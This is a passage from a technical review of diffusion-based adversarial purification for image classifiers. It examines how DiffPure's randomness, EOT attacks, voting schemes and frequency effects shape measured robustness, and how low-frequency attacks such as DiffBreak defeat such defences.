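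DiffPure also does well when the attacker cannot compute gradients. On SVHN, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the classifier and one that transfers images from an undefended model. DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier. (The published average for that classifier is 81.38%, which apparently includes its standard accuracy.) Some of DiffPure's lead may come from its random noise, which hinders query attacks.

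## Randomness and how a random defence is scored

DiffPure draws random numbers in both the forward and the reverse step, so purifying the same image twice gives slightly different results. This randomness makes DiffPure harder to attack, but it also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because the classifier may label the same image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

### Two ways in which noise can help

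Noise can smooth the decision. Averaged over many draws, the output changes only gradually with the input, so a small perturbation may not be enough to change the most likely class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose that a classifier gets an image right with probability $p>\tfrac12$ after the addition of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no perturbation with an l-2 length below

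$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the class that wins most often, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function.

The guarantee holds for any classifier that receives the noisy image, so it also covers a majority vote over many runs of DiffPure. At $t^*=0.1$, the forward noise corresponds to $\sigma\approx0.17$ for pixel values from 0 to 1 (calculated here with the noise schedule assumed earlier). If DiffPure classifies an image correctly in 99% of runs, no perturbation with an l-2 length below about 0.40 can change the vote. That is less than the usual l-2 budget of 0.5 and far less than 1.74, the l-2 length of the largest perturbation the l-infinity budget allows. The proof therefore covers only a small part of the robustness measured in experiments.

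Noise can also hinder the attacker. Each gradient the attacker computes depends on one set of random draws, and the defence uses a different set when it classifies the finished image. EOT reduces the resulting error by averaging gradients over many sets of draws, but even a perfect average is not the gradient for the draws the defence will use.

To separate the two effects, suppose every gradient entry has an average size of $m$ and a standard deviation of $3m$ between runs. The table shows how much one l-infinity step raises the loss on average, compared with a step along the exact average gradient.

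| Gradient available to the attacker | Relative rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| One random run | 0.26 |
| Average of 10 runs | 0.71 |
| Average of 20 runs | 0.86 |
| Perfect average | 1.00 |
| Gradient for the exact draws the defence will use | 2.53 |

With 20 samples, EOT comes close to the exact average. An attacker who knew the random draws would still do about two and a half times as well, and averaging over more samples cannot close that gap, so the randomness gives real protection as long as the draws stay secret.

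### The 2022 ablations

Nie and colleagues compared three ways of cleaning CIFAR-10 images with the same diffusion model. They tested each with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier against AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (VP-SDE) | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Deterministic denoising (VP-ODE) | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin sampling (LD-SDE) | 87.36% | 38.54% |

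VP-ODE makes only the reverse step deterministic, using the probability flow equation given earlier. The forward noise stays random. Nie and colleagues suggest that VP-ODE is more vulnerable because it has much less randomness.

Langevin sampling has no separate forward step. It starts from the attacked image, follows the score for clean images and adds noise along the way:

$$dx=\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big[s_\theta(x,0)-\frac{x-x_a}{\sigma^2}\Big]dt+\eta\sqrt{\lambda}\,dw.$$

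In this equation, $\lambda$ sets the speed, $\eta$ the amount of noise and $\sigma^2$ how weakly the image is tied to the input. Nie and colleagues searched a grid of 96 combinations and kept the best, with $\lambda=0.1$, $\eta=1$ and $\sigma^2=100$, which leaves almost no pull towards the input. Over the whole run, the added noise works out to a total standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$, about the same as in DiffPure's forward step. Langevin sampling still does badly, so randomness alone is not enough. Nie and colleagues think this is because it uses only the score for clean images, whereas DiffPure uses scores for many noise levels.

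All three results use adjoint gradients, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* points out that the accuracy of these gradients depends on the numerical solver. The 31-point gap between random and deterministic denoising may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack on the random version. Later comparisons with exact gradients support this. The additional figures come from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and from the comparison of DDPM and DDIM by Li and colleagues described earlier.

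| Comparison | Gradient | Random denoising | Deterministic denoising | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, VP-SDE and VP-ODE | Adjoint | 70.64% | 39.86% | 30.8 |
| Li and colleagues, DDPM and DDIM | Exact | 45.83% | 41.21% | 4.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, DDPM and DDIM | Exact | 47.27% | 42.19% | 5.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, EDM | Exact | 62.50% | 60.45% | 2.1 |

The attacks and models differ between rows, so only the gaps are comparable. Random denoising adds 31 points with adjoint gradients, but only two to five with exact gradients. The deterministic result is close to 40% in all of the first three rows, so the larger gap seems to arise because the adjoint method worked much worse on the random purifier. Against l-2 attacks, Liu and colleagues found no benefit from random denoising, with DDPM scoring 69.34% and the deterministic DDIM 70.02%.

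Nie and colleagues also varied the number of EOT samples. This did not affect robust accuracy against l-2 attacks. Against the other attacks, robust accuracy fell as the number increased, then levelled off at five samples for l-infinity attacks and at 20 for StAdv, so they used 20 throughout.

Liu and colleagues found that averaging exact gradients over more random samples made attacks much stronger. They ran PGD for 20 iterations on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Going from one EOT sample to ten lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%, and the other three purifiers they tested lost 12 or 13 points. More samples lowered accuracy further, but more slowly. A longer attack, with 200 iterations and 20 samples, reduced DiffPure to 48.93%. Robust accuracies measured with short attacks on random defences are therefore likely to be too high.

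In a third experiment, Nie and colleagues added randomness by drawing $t^*$ uniformly from a range around 0.1 for each purification. They attacked this defence with the RAND version of AutoAttack.

| Range of $t^*$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fixed) | 89.02% | 70.64% ± 0.39 |
| 0.085 to 0.115 | 88.86% | 72.14% ± 1.45 |
| 0.075 to 0.125 | 88.04% | 69.21% ± 2.74 |

Neither change in robust accuracy is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The wider range lowered standard accuracy by one percentage point and made robust accuracy much more variable.

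### An attacker who knows the random draws

Liu and colleagues argue that DiffPure's robustness comes mainly from randomness and that it can be weak at removing adversarial perturbations. To test this, they gave the attacker the random numbers that the defence would use. With those numbers known, the defence is a deterministic function, and the attacker can fit the perturbation to it.

The test used a DiffPure-style purifier built on DDPM, with $t^*=0.1$, and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The attack was PGD with 20 iterations at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, using exact gradients computed with checkpointing.

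| What the attacker knows in advance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No random draws | 47.27% |
| Forward noise | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise | 35.25% |
| Forward and reverse noise | 16.80% |

The defence loses about two points when the attacker knows only the forward noise, 12 when the attacker knows only the reverse noise, and 30 when the attacker knows both. The combined loss is more than twice the sum of the separate losses, so each source of noise provides much of the protection when the attacker knows the other. This may also explain why deterministic denoising reduces the score so little when the attacker has exact gradients but doesn't know the forward noise.

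DDIM, which has no reverse noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence against the usual explanation that forward noise washes out the perturbation. They argue that if this were the main mechanism, DDPM and DDIM should have behaved similarly in this test.

This argument goes too far. Noise washes out a perturbation only if the noise values are unknown. To someone who knows them, the forward step scales the image and adds a known pattern, so the perturbation is still fully visible. The theorem by Nie and colleagues averages over the noise and does not cover an attacker who knows the draws, so DDIM's collapse does not contradict it. The test does show that forward noise is not the only source of protection, since DDPM kept 45.41% when the attacker knew the forward noise.

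The 16.80% figure also does not estimate DiffPure's robustness in normal use, because the standard white-box attacker does not know the random draws. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could realistically know them after learning the seed or initial state of the random number generator. An operator should therefore keep the generator unpredictable, since a fixed seed, though convenient for reproducing experiments, would remove most of the protection.

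Purification with known noise still has some effect. Without a purifier, the same classifier had 0.00% robust accuracy, so purification kept about one image in six correctly classified under attack.

Liu and colleagues tested whether one perturbation could work for many draws of the noise. They gave the attacker 128 known draws and averaged the gradients over them. They took a single gradient-sign step on each of 128 images, then scaled the perturbation up and down and measured the loss. The loss rose only moderately, whereas a perturbation fitted to one draw raised it sharply. They conclude that no single direction works well for all draws.

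This result supports the idea that randomness provides real protection as well as making gradients harder to estimate. But the attack used only one step, and it may be hard to find the best direction for a group of draws in a single step. Longer EOT attacks find perturbations that work on most draws for many images, as the low accuracies in later evaluations show.

### More noise or better purification

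Liu and colleagues tested whether more randomness would better protect the classifier by adding a corrector, an extra sampling step that adds noise during denoising. DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77% under l-infinity attacks but fell from 75.78% to 74.22% under l-2 attacks. Standard accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%.

They also tried to improve the purification itself with Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which fine-tunes the diffusion model on images that contain adversarial perturbations, much as ADBM does. ADDT uses gradients to find perturbations that make a fixed classifier fail. Ordinary diffusion training uses Gaussian noise, so ADDT replaces the values in each perturbation with Gaussian ones but keeps their rank order. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as the perturbation has entries, then replaces the largest entry with the largest number, the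 second largest with the second largest, and so on. It then mixes the result with ordinary Gaussian noise.

Under the longer PGD attack, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. It also improved the purifiers' accuracy when the attacker knew all the random draws, so the gain does not depend only on randomness. Fine-tuning a DDPM purifier on clean images did not improve robust accuracy, which suggests that ADDT's gains came from its perturbations. DiffPure's gain was smaller under a corrected version of AutoAttack, from 56.25% to 58.20%.

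### Single runs, repeated submissions and votes

A deterministic defence either gets an image right or does not. For a random defence, each attacked image has a probability $p$ of being classified correctly, and the score depends on how the evaluation uses it. Suppose that DiffPure gets an attacked image right 80% of the time. The image passes a single test with probability 0.8. If the attacker can submit it ten times and needs only one error, it survives with probability

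$$0.8^{10}\approx0.11.$$

If the defence instead runs many purifications and returns the most common answer, it is almost certain to be right. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $p$, counting a vote as correct when more than half the runs are right.

| Correct in each run | All of ten submissions correct | Vote of 11 runs correct | Vote of 51 runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
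| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 75% | 93% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 25% | 7% |

Voting helps with images that the defence usually classifies correctly and hurts with those it usually gets wrong. Single-run accuracy cannot show which kind is more common. If every attacked image has a 70% chance of being classified correctly on each run, single-run accuracy is 70%, a vote over many runs gets nearly all the images right, and only 3% are classified correctly every time in ten submissions. If 70% of the images are always classified correctly and the rest never are, all three scores are 70%.

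The right score depends on how the defence is used. A single run is a fair model of a system that gives the attacker only one try. If an attacker can upload the same image repeatedly, the chance that the defence classifies it correctly every time matters more. That score needs to be compared with the same score on clean images, because a random defence sometimes misclassifies those too.

The same problem can occur inside an attack. Suppose an attack tests the image once at each of 100 iterations and counts any error as a success. An image with a 1% chance of error per test would survive all 100 tests with probability only $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, even if the attack had achieved nothing, so counting these errors makes the attack look too strong.

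Stopping at the first error can also leave an attack with weak adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues found that the RAND version of AutoAttack accepts an image after a single wrong answer. They changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. The results for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 were:

| Purifier | Original AutoAttack | Corrected AutoAttack | PGD, 20 iterations |
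|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction brings AutoAttack close to PGD for DiffPure and makes it slightly stronger for the other two. Premature acceptance is therefore a likely reason AutoAttack did so much worse than PGD in the 2023 evaluation with surrogate gradients. It may also have contributed to the high robust accuracy reported in 2022. The corrected attack on DDPM took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD.

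### Testing saved images again

Du and colleagues avoid both errors by scoring the saved images separately from the attack, as described earlier. They treat the defence as a deterministic classifier whose output is the average over all possible purifications:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big].$$

Here $T$ is the random purifier and $f$ gives the classifier's score for each class. To test how many runs are needed to approximate this average, they scored the three earlier attacks on 60 CIFAR-10 images with one, 30 and 50 runs per image.

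| Runs per image | Robust accuracy in the three trials | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 |
| 30 | 55.00%, 58.33%, 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 |
| 50 | 55.00%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 |

More runs made the results more consistent. The standard deviations are rough, because each comes from only three trials and a single image changes the result by 1.67 points. Repeating the runs does not remove the uncertainty of about six points that comes from testing so few images.

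In a separate check, Du and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times with 1, 20, 50 and 100 runs and compared the correct class's score with the highest score of a wrong class. With more runs, the two scores were clearly separated for more images. Scoring saved images is also much faster than attacking them again. For their energy-based purifier, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

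Their main results show the effect the voting calculation predicts. Using 50 runs instead of one raised DiffPure's robust accuracy under l-2 attacks but lowered it slightly under the stronger l-infinity attack. The l-infinity attack probably left more images with less than an even chance of being classified correctly.

Averaging class scores and voting can give different predictions. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 in six runs and trails by 3 in the other four. It wins the vote by six to four, but its average lead is −0.6, so the averaged classifier gets the image wrong. Evaluations that use different rules may therefore disagree on borderline images.

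*DensePure* (2022) purifies a noisy image several times and takes a majority vote on its class. Its experiments measure certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation up to a given size. Certified accuracy rose with the number of votes and had almost levelled off at 40 votes. More denoising steps raised it with voting but lowered it without. A likely reason is that a longer random process gives better but more variable images, and voting removes much of the variation.

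Voting is slow with DiffPure. At the V100 speed given earlier, 50 purifications of one CIFAR-10 image would take almost nine minutes if the processor ran them one after another.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that earlier evaluations overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers because they used flawed gradients and purified each attacked image only once. They consider a single purification unsafe because an attacker can resubmit the image, and propose a majority vote over several purified copies instead. Voting restored some robustness against standard gradient attacks, but not against their low-frequency attack, which changes the image smoothly over large areas.

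## Perturbations that purification leaves in place

The usual explanation of DiffPure is that the added noise overwhelms the adversarial perturbation and the reverse step then recovers the clean image. Robust accuracy tests this only indirectly, because a classifier can label a purified image correctly even if much of the perturbation remains.

The reverse step cannot literally recover the clean image, since its only information about that image comes from the attacked one. Let $y$ be the noisy image after scaling it back up to undo the fading. By Bayes' rule, an exact reverse process returns an image $\hat x$ with a probability proportional to

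$$p(\hat x)\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat x-y\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the density of natural images. (Kassis and colleagues quote a version of this formula in *DiffBreak*.) The first factor favours natural images and the second favours images close to $y$, which is the attacked image plus noise. The result is a natural image near the attacked one. The perturbation disappears only to the extent that it makes the image less natural.

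### How purifiers respond to small changes

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped how eight purifiers respond to small changes in the input. They tested DiffPure at $t^*=0.15$, four other diffusion purifiers and three simple filters on 100 photographs similar to those in ImageNet. For each photograph, they followed the same procedure:

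1. Purify the clean image ten times and average the results to get a baseline.
2. Add or subtract 16/255 at random for every colour value of the clean image.
3. Purify this noisy image ten times, average the results and subtract the baseline.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are five sets of differences.

A location counts as "purified" if its output never changed by more than 2/255. It counts as "smooth" if the output changed by more than that in all five trials and always in the same direction, even though the input noise went in both directions. All other locations are "sensitive".

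Wang and colleagues found many smooth locations and fewer purified ones. They conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation to restore the original input and more often smooths it into a consistent direction. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive locations.

The evidence for this is limited, as it comes from example maps without percentages. The baseline is the purified clean image, so even a "purified" location may differ from the original photograph. The noise is also random, not optimised to fool a classifier, and consists mostly of fine speckle. In a 256 × 256 image, patterns with at most eight cycles across the picture hold only about 0.3% of the noise's power (calculated here), so the maps show little about broad perturbations.

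Locations can also count as smooth by chance, because all five trials share one baseline. Suppose the input noise had no effect on a random purifier's output. The baseline and the five trial averages would then be six draws from the same distribution. In a third of cases, the baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six, so all five differences would have the same sign. The 2/255 threshold excludes some of these cases. But if a colour value varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10/255, about 12% of locations would still count as smooth (also a calculated figure).

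Attacks in the same work provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations against different systems, using 500 images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255, then passed the perturbed images through DiffPure to an ordinary ResNet-50.

| How the attacker made the perturbation | Misclassified after DiffPure |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 4.8% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 6.0% |
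| PGD through a mean filter | 7.4% |
| BPDA with a three-step DDIM purifier | 15.8% |
| PGD through a three-step DDIM purifier | 63.6% |

DiffPure neutralised almost all the perturbations aimed at the classifier alone, but most of those optimised through a similar purifier still worked. The outcome depends heavily on the perturbation, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion purifiers "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations" is too strong as a general statement.

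The perturbations optimised through DDIM also caused 94.2% of images to be misclassified after a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of a five-by-five block. Perturbations aimed at the classifier alone caused 31.4% to be misclassified. Averaging removes fine detail, so optimising through a diffusion purifier probably makes the perturbation coarser. However, coarseness at that scale is not enough to get past DiffPure (7.4% in the table).

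### Why fine detail disappears first

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, explain what Gaussian noise does to them. In natural images, the power $P(f)$ at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, while Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. The two powers add on average, so after DiffPure's forward step the total is

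$$\alpha P(f)+(1-\alpha).$$

The noise is stronger than the image at high frequencies, where it hides fine detail, and weaker at low frequencies, where broad patterns remain visible. Adding more noise hides progressively lower frequencies. The reverse process then has to generate the fine detail, but it can take the broad patterns from the input.

Later work describes the same imbalance. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives a typical exponent between 2 and 3, so the decline is at least as steep. According to *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025), low-frequency components have variances orders of magnitude higher than high-frequency ones.

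In the earlier Gaussian example, shifts survived in directions where the data vary a lot. The table below applies that example to different frequencies. Its values are calculations for a 32 × 32 greyscale image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum and a pixel variance of 0.2, not measurements of DiffPure.

| Cycles across the image | Share surviving at $t^*=0.1$ | Share surviving at $t^*=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
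| 2 | 96% | 83% |
| 4 | 84% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 23% |
| 16 | 25% | 7% |

Adding more noise would not solve the problem. Removing 90% of a pattern with one cycle across the image would require a $t^*$ of about 0.67. At that setting, the forward step scales the image's pixel values to a tenth of their original size, and the purifier would also remove 90% of the image's own broad patterns.

Pei and colleagues compared clean and adversarial images for several classifiers and attacks. They split each image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each wave pattern, and phases, which give its position. The damage to both tended to increase with frequency. Part of the effect on phase is expected, because high-frequency patterns are usually weaker, and a change of a given size shifts a weak pattern further than a strong one. The finding helps explain why DiffPure does well against ordinary attacks,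 since they do the most damage at high frequencies, which DiffPure's added noise hides most.

Pei and colleagues also prove that the forward step disrupts every frequency, and does so more as $t$ grows. This is compatible with the argument that fine detail disappears first, because the noise adds the same disturbance at every frequency, which changes a strong low-frequency pattern proportionally less.

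Some frequency-based attacks fail against a purifier. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification was highly effective against perturbations of pixels, amplitudes and phases. Its average gain over adversarial training was 66.49% for ResNet-50 and 15.97% for a vision transformer. The perturbations included high- and low-frequency distortions, so these averages do not show how well purification works against broad patterns alone, which should be the hardest to remove. The averages indicate robustness to an adaptive attacker only if the attacks took the purifier into account.

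### The low-frequency attack in DiffBreak

The low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues changes neighbouring pixels together. They argue that such changes are harder to mask with random noise. People also notice these changes less than abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the attacker can make them larger.

The attack limits LPIPS instead of l-infinity distance. LPIPS compares two images by the responses they produce in a neural network and is meant to reflect how similar they look to people. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, a value from earlier work, and discarded any result above it.

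They tested 256 images from each dataset. The defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The results for DiffPure were:

| Dataset and classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.54% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 0.00% |
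| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 0.00% |

Voting had preserved about 30% robust accuracy on ImageNet against l-infinity attacks, but it preserved none against this attack. GDMP, which guides purification towards the input, kept at most 0.39% on either dataset.

A broad perturbation may survive purification better, and the LPIPS limit may also allow a stronger one. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but the second probably matters, because an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept only 0.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or two of the 256 images.

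To explain why purification fails, Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem that an attack through the whole defence effectively targets the diffusion model and makes it produce images from an "adversarial distribution". In their notation, the network's parameters depend on the input, although its weights never change. The proof shows that following the gradient makes misclassification more likely on average over the purifier's random outputs. This holds for any attack that uses the full gradient, and it does not establish whether the outputs look unnatural or how much of the perturbation remains in them.

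### TARO and a second test

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, tested the low-frequency attack on a version of DiffPure that uses an EDM diffusion model, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0%. This supports the result in *DiffBreak* with a different diffusion model, but the test used only 64 images and three trials. Even if none of 64 images is classified correctly, the true accuracy could be as high as about 5%.

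Their own defence, TARO, replaces the single denoising run with repeated small corrections. At each step, the two-level version adds a small and a larger amount of noise to the current image and denoises both copies. The copy with less noise gives a fine estimate $u_f$ of the clean image, and the other gives a coarse estimate $u_c$. TARO then moves the image towards the target

$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c),$$

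where $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. Wesego and Rooshenas argue that the coarse estimate contains less of the perturbation, while the fine one restores details that the classifier needs.

The best settings fit this explanation only partly. Against l-infinity attacks, robust accuracy was highest at $\gamma=1.5$, which gives the coarse estimate a weight of −0.5, so the target lies beyond the fine estimate, away from the coarse one.

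For the low-frequency test, they used a variant called TARO-2-AA, which adds a model of adversarial perturbations from their earlier defence, AAOpt. That model was trained on generated attacks. They also generated adversarial images against the EDM version of DiffPure and tested the other defences on them.

| Defence | Attacked directly | Attack transferred from DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| One denoising step | 0.0% | – |
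| DiffPure with EDM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.41% ± 4.4 | 93.2% ± 2.9 |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.10% ± 1.5 | 94.7% ± 1.4 |

Most of the improvement was already present in AAOpt, and the further gain of 4.7 points is uncertain with only 64 images. The table does not include TARO without the perturbation model. If the frequency account is right, a broad pattern should survive in both the fine and coarse estimates and so remain in the target. The perturbation model may therefore account for most of TARO's effect.

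The high scores also depend on the quality of the attacker's gradients. TARO treats its target as a constant when it updates the image, which can hide from the attacker how the target depends on the input. When Wesego and Rooshenas stopped treating the target as a constant, robust accuracy fell by only one or two points under an l-infinity PGD attack that approximated the gradient using one step of the purification loop.

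When AutoAttack was run through the whole loop on 128 images, robust accuracy was 71.09% for plain TARO-2 and 87.50% for TARO-2-AA. Plain TARO-2 had 88.27% under the PGD attack. The same study re-evaluated CLIPure, another purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions, 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0.0% when the attack used complete gradients. Independent tests of TARO-2-AA would therefore be valuable.

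### What purification assumes about the attack

The 0% results were obtained under an LPIPS limit, so they do not update the estimates of DiffPure's l-infinity robustness. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the change to each colour value, while an LPIPS limit restricts the overall visual difference. A smooth change can therefore exceed 8/255 at many pixels and still be within the LPIPS limit. Each threat model includes images that the other forbids, and there is no fixed conversion between the two budgets.

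Wang and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance of 0.0258 for their l-infinity attack at 4/255, about half the limit in *DiffBreak*. When they limited their own version of the DiffBreak attack to the same distance, it fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of images, compared with 63.6% for the l-infinity attack. But their version used ordinary PGD steps, and their description does not include the smoothing that makes the original attack low-frequency, so the comparison does not test broad perturbations at equal visibility.

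The low-frequency results bear on the claim that purification needs no assumption about the attack. In the 2022 test on unseen threats, DiffPure kept at least 55% accuracy against each of the three attacks. But it relies on the assumption that a perturbation looks different from the natural variation between images. A change in broad patterns of light and colour can violate this assumption and still be hard to notice.

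TARO-2-AA addresses the problem by learning from examples of attacks, so its 90.10% result is not evidence that purification works without them. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that such a perturbation model makes the defence dependent on the attacks used in training.

The purifier that Pei and colleagues propose relies on ordinary attacks doing little damage at low frequencies. At every denoising step, it copies the low-frequency amplitudes of the attacked image into its estimate and keeps the low-frequency phases close to those of the attacked image. This preserves more of the original picture, but it would also preserve much of any perturbation that an attacker placed at low frequencies.
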